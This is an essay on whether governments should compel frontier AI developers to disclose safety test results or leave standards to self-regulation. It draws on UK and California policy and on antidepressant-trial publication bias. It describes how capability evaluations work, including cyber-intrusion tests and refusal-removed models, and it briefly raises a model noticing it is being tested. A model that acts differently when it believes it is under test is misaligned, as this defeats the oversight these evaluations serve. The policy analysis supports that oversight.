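# Compelled disclosure of frontier AI safety test results, compared with self-regulation by developers

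## Safety tests, standards and how the dispute began

Compelled disclosure legally requires companies that build AI models to give specified information about those models to a government body, the public, or both. The information most often at issue is the results of safety tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Under the rival approach, self-regulation, companies write, apply and enforce their own rules for testing and release, individually or through an industry body. The two approaches can coexist, but they differ on who should decide when a model is safe enough to release and what evidence other people may see.

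The dispute starts from the fact that a handful of companies hold the models, the specialist staff and most of the test results, while governments can make binding rules but lack most of the evidence to base them on. Supporters of compelled disclosure want developers to give governments that evidence, while supporters of self-regulation would rather let developers write the rules because they already have it.

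### What happens to a test result

A safety test, or evaluation, is a structured trial of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Tests of dangerous capabilities have drawn the most political attention, and two designs show roughly how they work.

For biological risk, testers can run an uplift trial. They randomly split people without specialist training into two groups and give both the same task, such as planning laboratory work that stands in for making a pathogen. One group may use the model, while the other has only the internet. Biologists grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them, and the difference between the average scores is the "uplift". Testers may use a version of the model with its refusals removed by the developer, because refusals make it hard to measure what the model can do and someone may later find a way around them.

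To assess cyber risk, testers can give the model control of an attacking computer inside a simulated company network and record how far it gets without human help. The model has to find a weak machine, steal a password, move to the next machine and reach a protected database. The result depends heavily on elicitation, which is the tester's effort to bring out the model's full ability through prompts, tools and computing time. A model that looks harmless after one short attempt may reach the database when given better tools and more computing time.

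A hypothetical example shows what happens to such a result before it reaches the public. A model gets 20 attempts to break into a network and reach its database, which takes ten steps. It reaches the database twice. Six attempts stop at step eight or nine, eight stall around step four, and four end almost at once because the testing software crashes.

The raw logs record all of this, including every command and error message. A reader could see that the model did not cause the crashes, find out what stopped the six near misses, and check whether the model ever wrote that it seemed to be in a test. But logs are also long and tedious to read, and those from biological tests sometimes contain hazardous information.

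In the internal report, staff summarise the logs as a success count (two in 20 runs), a chart and a few transcripts they found telling. They also judge whether the model has crossed a threshold in the company's safety framework, its standing policy on which risks it tests for, at what thresholds, and what it does when a model crosses one. The report leaves out most of the individual runs, so readers can't check them for scoring mistakes.

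The developer then describes the model and summarises its safety tests in a document called a system card. Its editors have good reasons to leave out some details, because some would help an attacker, some are commercial secrets, and test questions lose their value if later models can train on them. The network test might appear only as "an average of about five steps out of ten", which doesn't show that two attempts succeeded completely. Unless a law requires it, the company chooses whether to publish the number of attempts and the computing budget.

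If a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts, the developer might say in a launch post or press briefing that it cannot reliably carry out such an attack on its own. That is true, but an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A security official would want to know that probability and could not calculate it from the public summary.

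The biological trial's result is also hard to interpret from a one-line summary. "No significant uplift" may mean that the model gave the novices little help, or that the trial had too few participants to detect the help they got. Readers need the group sizes and the spread of the scores to tell which, and a one-line summary leaves these out.

Nobody in this story has lied. The same company has done all the condensing, though, and it has a product to launch.

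### Kinds of disclosure and kinds of standard

Much of the argument about disclosure is therefore about which of these layers should leave the company and who should receive them. A government body with secure premises can receive logs that are too hazardous to publish, and it can act on them if it has the staff and the legal powers. How much the public gains from this depends on how far it can trust that body. Publication lets rival scientists, customers, insurers and journalists look for faults, but only in an edited text. Legislators can require extensive disclosure in private, more limited disclosure in public, or both, and in each case they have to specify whether they want raw results or summaries. A duty to publish a summary compels a company to release a text it wrote itself. A duty to disclose results doesn't oblige a developer to run tests, so one that runs no biological tests has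 no biological results to hand over.

"Standard" can also mean several things. A standard for testing would specify, in the network example, how many attempts the model gets, with what tools and budget, and who checks the scoring. A standard for acceptable risk would specify what result is too dangerous. It might require further safeguards before the sale of any model that completes the attack even once in 20 attempts. A standard for management practice concerns the company more than the model, and would cover matters such as who signs off a release, when staff must repeat a test and how an employee can raise an alarm. Developers' technical knowledge matters most for testing standards. Setting a limit on risk is partly a choice about how much danger other people should have to bear, which cannot be settled by test data alone. So the claim that developers know best, and the opposing claim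 that disclosure would let standards rest on evidence, are both stronger for testing methods than for limits on risk.

### Bletchley and the British pledge

British politicians framed the dispute around test results early on, and they started from a shared premise. On 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak (2023) pointed out in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety. He argued that they did not always understand what their models might become capable of, that they had an incentive to compete on speed, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework".

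Sunak nevertheless declined to legislate. He called a presumption in favour of innovation a point of principle, and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". When a questioner pressed him the same morning, he repeated both points and added, according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*, that encouraging innovation had historically been the right approach for the UK. He chose instead to build expertise inside government. He had put £100 million into a taskforce and now announced an AI Safety Institute (today the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI), which would examine new models using the privileged access companies had already granted.

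At the summit, ten governments and the European Union turned this approach into an agreement with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out their statement. China, which Sunak had invited, is not listed. The parties agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks, before and after deployment. They accepted that developers have a responsibility to devise and conduct safety tests, and that governments have a responsibility for the overall framework, "including in relation to standard setting". Governments would plan to share evaluation outcomes with other countries where they could do so safely, and to develop shared testing methods and, "in due course", shared standards.

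The UK government's press release presented the text as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether frontier models are safe. That is fair as a statement of intent, but the text contains no duty on a company to hand over a result or to open a model before release, no timetable, and no consequence for a company that does neither. The standards it mentions are mostly for testing, and it sets no limit on acceptable risk. Its role for governments in ensuring that outside evaluations happen applies to models "developed within their countries". Eight of the ten companies were American, and most of the models that Britain's new testing institute wanted to test were developed abroad.

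Labour, then in opposition, responded on the day the statement appeared. The party promised to require companies to report before training models above a certain capability threshold and to carry out safety tests under independent oversight (LBC, *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements*, 2023). Three days earlier, President Biden had signed an order that included reporting duties for American developers.

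In February 2024 Peter Kyle, the shadow technology secretary, promised that Labour would require AI developers to share their test results. The Guardian reported him saying that lawmakers had been "behind the curve" on social media and that Labour would not repeat the mistake with AI. His comparison assumes that social media companies knew things about their products that legislators learned too late. Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data* describes a plan to put the Bletchley agreement into law. Companies would have to share their test data, tell officials if they planned to develop systems above a certain level of capability, and test with independent oversight.

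"Test data" suggests something closer to the logs than to the system card, though the phrase could cover either. The data was to go to officials, so the pledge was mainly about disclosure to government, and publication was a separate matter. No bill followed that could have settled the details.

Sunak and Kyle agreed that developers should not be the only judges of their own models and that officials should see the evidence. They disagreed about whether to legislate before or after understanding the models. Sunak's argument for waiting works well against standards for acceptable risk, since a limit written in 2023 for models that nobody understood could easily have been wrong. It works less well against a duty to disclose, which is one way for a government to learn about the models. A defender of Sunak could reply that such a duty also needs definitions (which models, which tests, in how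 much detail), and that companies already giving officials access might give guarded, legalistic answers once a statute applied. The strength of that reply depends on how freely the companies were giving access.

In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the new institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models for pre-release testing, which was meant to be a focus of its work. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the MPs wanted the next government to identify any developer that had refused access, in contravention of the Bletchley agreement. "Contravention" is a strong word for a text with so few obligations. A company could withhold its model and still argue that it had honoured every sentence, which tends to support Kyle's case for a statute.

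### What became of the pledge

Labour went into the 2024 election promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won, and Kyle became technology secretary. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its programme, the new government said it intended to place requirements on those developers, but the official wording no longer included the duty to share test data. The law firm Bird & Bird noted in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* that neither the speech nor the briefing notes indicated what the requirements would be, so it looked to Kyle's February remarks for a clue.

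The bill then made very little progress. In October 2025 a witness told a parliamentary committee that, "if rumours are to be believed", the consultation on it had slipped into the new year, according to evidence published by UK Parliament. The witness expected a narrow bill because the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". In December LabourList's opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) attributed the absence of a bill to competing priorities and urged the party to keep its promise. That month a minister told MPs that the approach to AI laws was to balance growth and safety and to stay adaptable, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025). This position was similar to Sunak's. By June 2026 Lord Holmes was calling in the Lords for an end to the "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal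 approach", in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026).

The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The report called for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and risk-based rules for others. It followed an inquiry that began in July 2025 and included ten oral evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. The committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, so its bill would reach far beyond the handful of companies in Labour's manifesto.

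On testing, however, the committee's position was close to Kyle's original one. Existing law applies mainly when somebody deploys an AI system, so it puts responsibility more on users than on designers. Regulators have no power to test a system before release or to block it. The committee's press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI*, pointed out that developers deal with AISI voluntarily because the institute has no statutory power. The government had two months to respond. Privacy International, a campaign group that favours legislation and gave evidence to the inquiry, says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed with no commitments.

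Ministers seem to have been undecided in the autumn. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Days later the government announced a package of AI security plans that included "tweaks to legislation" and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). Backbenchers and peers had meanwhile been introducing their own bills. The latest was an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* places in a series of private members' bills on AI. Such bills seldom become law without government support.

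The most direct successor to Kyle's pledge was *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The committee praised AISI but said that officials who rely on voluntary cooperation can't be sure of testing a new model before its release or of hearing about incidents. Nor can they be sure that a company will act if they disagree with it about how safe a model is. The ten gaps it identified in British safeguards included the lack of statutory powers of access to models and the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims. It also acknowledged that firms based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdictional reach, develop most of the leading models, which is a difficulty for any British statute.

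According to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee proposed an AI Safety and Security Bill for the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. Developers of high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. The committee had heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. In response, it proposed that ministers answerable to Parliament decide what risks society should accept, AISI supply the technical evidence, and the regulator enforce the result. This goes well beyond sharing test data, since the regulator could also delay or prohibit a release.

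The government had not taken up the proposal by the start of December. On 30 November Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. According to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he cited a letter in which AISI warned that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Officials knew more after three years of government testing, but the ignorance that Sunak gave as his reason to wait remained. It may always remain if models keep changing faster than testers can study them.

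Burnham wanted developers to be open about what they know and to report incidents quickly, and he wanted independent experts to be able to check their work. He hoped to secure international agreement on this during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, with AISI publishing proposed standards for discussion beforehand. In the meantime, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he had asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The one bill he promised to pass, on cyber security, would make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours.

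## The case for compelling developers to disclose test results

Burnham's appeal for transparency leaves each developer to decide how much to reveal. People who would rather have a statute rely, with variations, on one line of argument:

1. Developers hold most of the evidence about how dangerous their models are.
2. A developer gains from withholding a bad result or describing it kindly.
3. A regulator who sees only the results that developers choose to show will set the wrong standard.
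4. If the law compels every developer to report the same results in the same form, the regulator can compare one company's models with another's.
5. Over time, the comparison shows which tests predict harm and which safeguards work.
6. The regulator can then write standards on that basis and revise them as more evidence comes in.

Most of this argument is empirical. It depends on whether developers hold most of the evidence, whether they hide unfavorable results, and whether comparing their results would show which tests predict harm. The claim about prediction has the least support, because it is a forecast of what officials would learn from data they don't yet have. The claim that uniform results allow comparison is nearly true by definition, but only if the law specifies the tests as well as the reporting format. The last premise is only partly empirical, because setting a limit on risk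 also means choosing how much risk to accept.

Selective disclosure can lead regulators to set the wrong standard when they don't know which tests a company has run. If a company runs twelve tests and describes the best five, nobody outside can tell that seven are missing. The argument is weaker when officials know which tests took place, because they can treat silence as bad news. If a company publishes four biological test results for one model and three for the next, officials who know that the company ran the fourth test again can assume that it went badly. Any company with a good result would then publish it to escape suspicion, and companies would disclose all their results without a law. The case for compulsion therefore depends on requiring companies to say which tests they have run, as well as to report the results.

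### The evidence dilemma

Sunak's reason for waiting was that nobody yet understood the technology. That is one half of the "evidence dilemma", a term that Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took from an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts early has to rely on weak evidence, and its measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If it waits for strong evidence, that evidence may come from the harm itself. It may also have no time left to respond if capabilities jump suddenly.

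Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the California report in September 2024, after he vetoed SB 1047, a state safety bill. The report doesn't endorse any particular law, but in response to the dilemma it proposes starting with policies that produce evidence. A mistaken duty to disclose does less harm than a mistaken limit on what companies may release. Disclosure lets officials find out sooner whether the fears about frontier models are right, and if those fears prove exaggerated, the main loss is the cost of compliance.

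Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". They trust developers' expertise and would let them keep designing their own tests and safeguards. But they say developers should publish what they do and what they find, and outsiders should be able to check it through independent evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents. They would usually make the information public, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm. For some material they would accept a narrower audience, such as a government agency or a certified auditor.

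Proponents also list benefits for governments in particular. If legislators know what companies already do about a risk, they can tell whether a new rule is necessary. Enforcement agencies can send their limited staff where the problems are, and departments that buy AI systems can check what they are buying. In 2024, companies were volunteering rather little. An index of 14 major developers that year gave average scores for openness of 47% on risks, 31% on measures to reduce them, and 15% on what models did after release. These scores cover only what companies published, so a company that told officials everything in private could still score badly.

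The report supports its approach with historical cases, though they don't all support the same part of its argument. The first is the internet, whose early designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers were already publishing warnings about computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a Cornell graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day. By the time the internet became a commercial system, its weak design had become hard to change. This is good evidence for acting early, but it has little to do with disclosure, since the researchers had published their warnings.

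Tobacco is a closer parallel. Cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about the harm. "Doubt is our product", one executive wrote. When federal regulation arrived in 1966, it required only a one-line warning on the packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Bommasani and colleagues rightly count this as a failure of transparency. But outside scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and the US Surgeon General had done so officially in 1964. Officials knew enough by 1966 to require a stronger warning, and the companies lobbied them out of it.

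The tobacco case also suggests that the risk of future lawsuits is a weak incentive to disclose. After a 1998 settlement, the manufacturers had to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years, and Bommasani and colleagues may be right to conclude that early openness can protect a company from lawsuits. But the industry had decades of sales before it paid, and most of the executives who chose secrecy in 1954 did not have to deal with the settlement. A developer racing to release its next model has even less reason to consider a lawsuit that might come 40 years later.

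The report's third case is the energy companies of the 1960s to 1980s. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's scientists later projected global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83%, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. In 1980 the institute published an optimistic booklet about fossil fuels, six months after an engineer had warned its internal task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Here too, academics outside the industry had reached similar results. Disclosure would still have helped because an admission by the companies would have been much harder to dismiss, but that benefit is different from giving officials facts they lacked.

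Bommasani and colleagues say they don't attribute the motives of tobacco and oil companies to AI developers. In one respect, the case for disclosure is stronger for AI than for either industry, because outsiders depend more on the developer for evidence. Epidemiologists could count deaths among smokers without a cigarette company's help, but nobody can test an unreleased model unless its developer allows it. Even after release, outsiders usually have access only to the model with its refusals in place, and not to the records of how it behaved in training.

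The report balances these failures with three short examples of regulation that worked: pesticides, building codes and seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968, despite the industry's opposition and without making cars less useful. The pesticide example is the most instructive here. American regulators examine toxicity studies before they register a product, and they review it again as the science changes. They can also grant conditional registrations and emergency exemptions. This process is fairly close to the cycle of evidence, standard and revision that supporters of compelled disclosure have in mind, but it depends on the regulators' power to keep a product off the market.

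### What the drug regulator could see

A study in medicine measured how far a chosen set of results departs from the full set, which none of these cases does. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared what doctors could read about antidepressants with what the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had in its files. For 12 drugs that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004, they collected the agency's reviews of every short-term, placebo-controlled trial at doses it later approved. Colleagues had obtained some of these reviews through freedom of information requests. The team then searched for a published article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturers when they found none.

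| | In the journals | In the FDA's files |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 51 | 74 |
| Trials with a positive result | 48 (94%) | 38 (51%) |
| Average effect size | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Of the 38 positive trials, in which the drug beat placebo on the main outcome named in advance, 37 were published. The other 36 trials had negative or doubtful results. Only three of those were published as such, 22 were never published, and 11 were published as if they had succeeded. The articles on those 11 replaced the main outcome with a favourable result, and nine of them left out the failed outcome altogether.

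The effect size is the difference between the average scores of the drug and placebo groups, divided by the spread of scores among patients. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A doctor who read every article would have overestimated the effect of these drugs by 32% (0.41 instead of 0.31). For individual drugs, the overestimate ranged from 11% to 69%.

By the FDA's figures, the published trials had an average effect of 0.37. So about 0.06 of the 0.10 gap came from leaving out unpublished trials, and about 0.04 from how the articles described the published ones. A system card can mislead in the same two ways, since its editors may omit a test or summarise it generously. A law that requires developers to mention every test but lets them choose the summary would address only the first problem.

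The FDA had the complete evidence because its rules applied before anyone knew the results. A company must register every trial it intends to use to support an application to sell a drug. It must set out in the protocol exactly how staff will collect and analyse the data, and later report the results by those methods. It also gives the FDA the raw data so that the agency's own statisticians can repeat the analysis. Fixing the main outcome in advance prevents a company from choosing whichever outcome happens to look like a success. If a useless drug is measured on 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false success, the chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

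In the network test described earlier, similar rules would require the developer to file the number of attempts, the tools, the computing budget and the scoring rule before the first run. It could not later switch the measure from "reached the database" to "average steps completed", or wait until it had seen the scores to decide whether the four crashed runs count. Excluding those runs raises the success rate from 10% to 12.5%.

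The antidepressant study has limits as evidence. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held articles back or journals had rejected them. When they combined the trials for each drug, all 12 drugs still did better than placebo. They also studied benefits rather than harms, and harms matter most in the AI case. Even a regulator with the full data can miss harms. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes how suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts among patients on antidepressants went unreported because they had been coded as "emotional lability", treatment failure or dropping out of the trial.

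The FDA saw all the trial results before it approved the drugs, but doctors and patients had only the journals and overestimated the drugs' benefits. A government that relies on system cards to judge frontier models can be misled in the same way, because developers choose which results to include.

### The record of the duty to publish

In 2007, Congress tried to give the public access to the results regulators see by requiring the sponsors of many clinical trials to post them on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completing the trial. Full regulations took effect in 2017. When researchers at Oxford checked the first trials covered by the regulations, only 41% had reported on time, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *Study shows more than half of United States clinical trials fail* (2020). InSight+, an Australian medical news site, reported that the share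 rose to 64% when late reports were included, so more than a third of the trials had posted no results.

Universities, hospitals and governments broke the rule on reporting clinical trial results much more often than drug companies did, and trials sponsored by the US government were the least likely to report on time. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) called compliance "poor, and not improving" and thought a lack of enforcement probably explained it.

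The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day. By 2022, it had not collected more than $5 billion in fines that it could have imposed. In March 2026, nearly 20 years after Congress created the duty to report results, FDA staff wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack the required results, and asked for voluntary compliance (FDA, 2026). The agency had found no results for 29.6% of the trials it examined, Clinical Leader (2026) reported. That figure covers only studies the agency thought "highly likely" to fall under the law, according to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026).

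The law has a better record where sponsors needed something from the FDA. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials behind the approval of drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions. Of the 101 trials from before the law applied, 10 had posted results on the website. All 41 of the later trials had, most of them within 30 days of the drug's approval. Among unsuccessful trials, 17 of the 29 from before the law went unpublished or were published with a misleading interpretation, compared with one of the six from afterwards. Six is a very small sample, and trials that support an approval tend to be the ones that succeeded. But the contrast with the 41% figure suggests that sponsors report promptly when they need the regulator's approval to sell a drug, and less promptly when they face an unenforced fine.

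The reporting of antidepressant trials improved, though it is hard to say how much of this was due to the law. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. The share of unsuccessful trials that journals reported straightforwardly had risen from 11% to 47%, and the inflation of the effect had fallen from 0.10 to 0.05. They thought the new rules had played a major part but allowed that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought about much of the improvement anyway.

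Misleading reporting also persisted with newer drugs. The maker of one, desvenlafaxine, ran two trials that failed. They were published only as a single "pooled analysis", which departed from the agreed method of accounting for patients who dropped out and reported a significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials using the original method, they found an effect of 0.10, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.28, so the combined results did not show a benefit over placebo. Readers of the published article could therefore reach the wrong conclusion even though it included both trials.

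This record supports compelled disclosure of AI test results less strongly than the 2008 study does, because a statute alone will not produce the results. However, monitoring a handful of developers would take much less work than monitoring thousands of trial sponsors, many of them university departments with no compliance staff. Disclosure would also depend on which tests the law covered. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that most of the more than 500,000 studies listed on ClinicalTrials.gov fall outside the 2007 law, which exempts early-stage drug trials, observational research and much else. A law on AI tests would need similar exemptions, and developers would have some freedom to design their testing to qualify for them.

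### Who holds the position, and how far they take it

Supporters of compelled disclosure agree more on the reasons for it than on the form it should take. Labour's pledge of February 2024 would have required developers to give test data to officials, but included little about informing the public. In California, supporters emphasized publication. Senator Scott Wiener's press release of July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented his bill, SB 53, as an application of "trust but verify". Wiener's main argument was that leading developers had already promised to test their models and adopt safety protocols, so a law would hold all of them to those promises and create "a level playing field". This addresses a real problem, because a company that publishes a worrying result on its own gives its rivals an advantage, and so may keep quiet even though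 it would be glad to see everyone publish.

After SB 53 became law, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a sequel to the California report in November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, with Scott Singer again as lead writer. Singer and his co-writers describe the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because it generates evidence for later policies, and call it a first step. They want California to build its capacity for evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. The position also has supporters in the industry. One of the co-writers has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has gone to OpenAI.

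Belfield (2024) proposed a much stronger version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, with the sharing of test results as the first step. Developers would hand over the results of their own tests. Independent bodies such as UK AISI would then run tests themselves, with direct access to the model and perhaps to its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Eventually, regulators would decide whether a developer could release a high-risk model, and could demand more tests, more safeguards or further training first. A company that refused to take part would lose the right to accumulate the chips it needs to train such models.

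### From seeing results to setting standards

The weakest step in the argument is from giving regulators test results to enabling them to set standards. The drug precedent supports this step less than it appears to, because the FDA already had a standard when it received the antidepressant results. It decides whether to approve a drug by asking whether trials provide "substantial evidence of effectiveness", and it used the results to judge particular drugs against that standard. Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent. Disclosure is supposed to help governments work out what the standard should be, which is a much more ambitious aim.

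There may also be too few cases to learn from. Belfield estimated that governments could focus on five to ten companies, each able to do one or two frontier training runs a year. That gives at most about 20 models a year, and the harms that worry governments most are rare. Even with several times as many models, a regulator would wait a long time to learn which biological tests predict an attack.

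Safeguards make it even harder to tell whether a test predicts harm. Suppose a model does alarmingly well on a biological test, so its developer adds strong protections, and no attack follows. The absence of an attack doesn't show whether the test gave a useful warning or a false alarm. A regulator would learn faster about things that happen often, such as how frequently users get round a particular safeguard, or whether two companies' cyber tests rank the same models in the same order. This assumes that the tests measure something worth comparing, which is a separate dispute.

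A government may also lack the will to act on disclosed results. American officials had the evidence on smoking in 1966 but required only a one-line warning on cigarette packets. Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency is "often insufficient" on its own and needs independent verification. Verification would have done little to strengthen the cigarette warning, though, because scientific uncertainty was no longer what held the government back.

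Disclosure is more likely to help set standards for testing. If officials could see how ten companies measure the same risk, they could identify the better methods and require every developer to use them, without waiting for a disaster to show which ones work.

The precedents that best limited risk, drug and pesticide regulation, combined disclosure with the power to refuse a sale. That power gave companies a reason to hand over bad results and let the regulator act on them. Supporters of a law that only requires disclosure therefore have to explain what will make companies comply and who will act on what they report. The release decisions Belfield describes would answer both questions, but they would also require officials to judge models that, according to the first premise of the argument for disclosure, developers understand better than anyone else.

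## The case for letting developers set the standards

Supporters of self-regulation argue that because developers understand frontier models best, they should decide how to test them and what to do about the results. In the autumn of 2026, this view had powerful supporters. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, advocated a "lighter touch regulatory stance" and argued that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). Vice President JD Vance praised the Trump administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

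Few developers defend pure self-regulation, though. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that the industry would mostly fund and the federal government would back. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, passing them would become a condition of deployment in the United States. Dario Amodei of Anthropic would rather have a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Altman says he would welcome a federal framework, but that the leading developers must set up a standards body even if the government doesn't support one, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). The three disagree mainly about who should have final authority.

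### Arguments for industry standards

Testing a frontier model takes scarce specialists and a lot of computing time, because testers who fail to draw out a model's full abilities can make a dangerous model look harmless. Hassabis wrote that industry would have to provide most of the money for his proposed body "to attract world-class technical talent" and pay for large-scale testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The US government has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). People involved in the industry's plans doubt it has the technical capacity or funding to test the most advanced models, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, which summarises a report by The Information.

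The shortage of testers is real, but it has more to do with who pays for testing than with who sets the standards. A government could charge developers a fee and use it to hire testers. Expertise also doesn't settle how much risk the public should accept, which is the subject of Altman's remark about "some bad things".

Supporters also say that test methods change too fast for legislation. Hassabis would update the tests quarterly at first and drop outdated ones, according to The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models*. The voluntary commitments that the White House obtained in July 2023 show the advantage of informality, because their definition of covered models could be changed without amending a statute. They originally covered models more powerful than any then released, and named GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others for comparison. When more companies signed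 that September, the White House changed the definition to cover models more powerful than each company's own best, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

A related worry is that early rules keep bad tests in use. Suppose a legislature in 2023 had required every developer to check whether its chatbot answered questions about pathogens. That test would reveal little about a later model that can break into a network on its own. Companies would still have to run it, would have a reason to train their models to do well on it, and could cite a pass as proof that they had done their duty. A company that fears a lawsuit may also choose the test least likely to produce an embarrassing result. Wang and colleagues, who are mostly critical of voluntary commitments, accept that these commitments let companies try different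 approaches and pursue aims other than minimising legal risk.

The pace of change in testing and the flaws in existing tests are good reasons not to write particular tests into statutes. They are weaker objections to a law that requires developers to disclose whatever tests they ran, or to one that lets an agency revise the methods. Speed is still a concern with an agency, because its revisions can also take years.

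Another argument is that companies share sensitive findings more freely with one another than with officials. A method that defeats one developer's safeguards may also defeat its competitors', and a quick warning lets them fix the flaw. Telling a regulator might instead lead to an investigation, or to publicity before the flaw is fixed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and good practice, exists partly to help developers share such findings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed on terms for sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

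Outsiders can't see what the Forum's members exchange, so they have to trust that the members are candid. xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Forum in July 2026, according to TechCentral. A law could also give companies some of the same freedom to be frank by guaranteeing that officials keep reports confidential and don't use them to punish the company that made them.

Finally, supporters argue that carelessness is already expensive, because customers can leave and courts can award damages. Voluntary commitments may add to the legal risk. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that such commitments can in time shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them.

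Liability works badly for the largest harms, however. Suppose a company worth $200 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $20 billion. But the company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so its expected bill is at most $2 billion, and on financial grounds alone it would spend no more than that on prevention. Reputation has a different weakness, because customers can punish only the carelessness they find out about. Defenders of self-regulation can answer this with a well-known economic theory, which predicts that companies will reveal how safe they are without a law.

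### Silence as bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published versions of the argument in 1981. In it, sellers can prove the quality of their products but don't have to, and buyers take silence as a sign of low quality. Sellers with the best products disclose first. This lowers the average quality among those who remain silent, which gives sellers with the next best products a reason to disclose, and so on.

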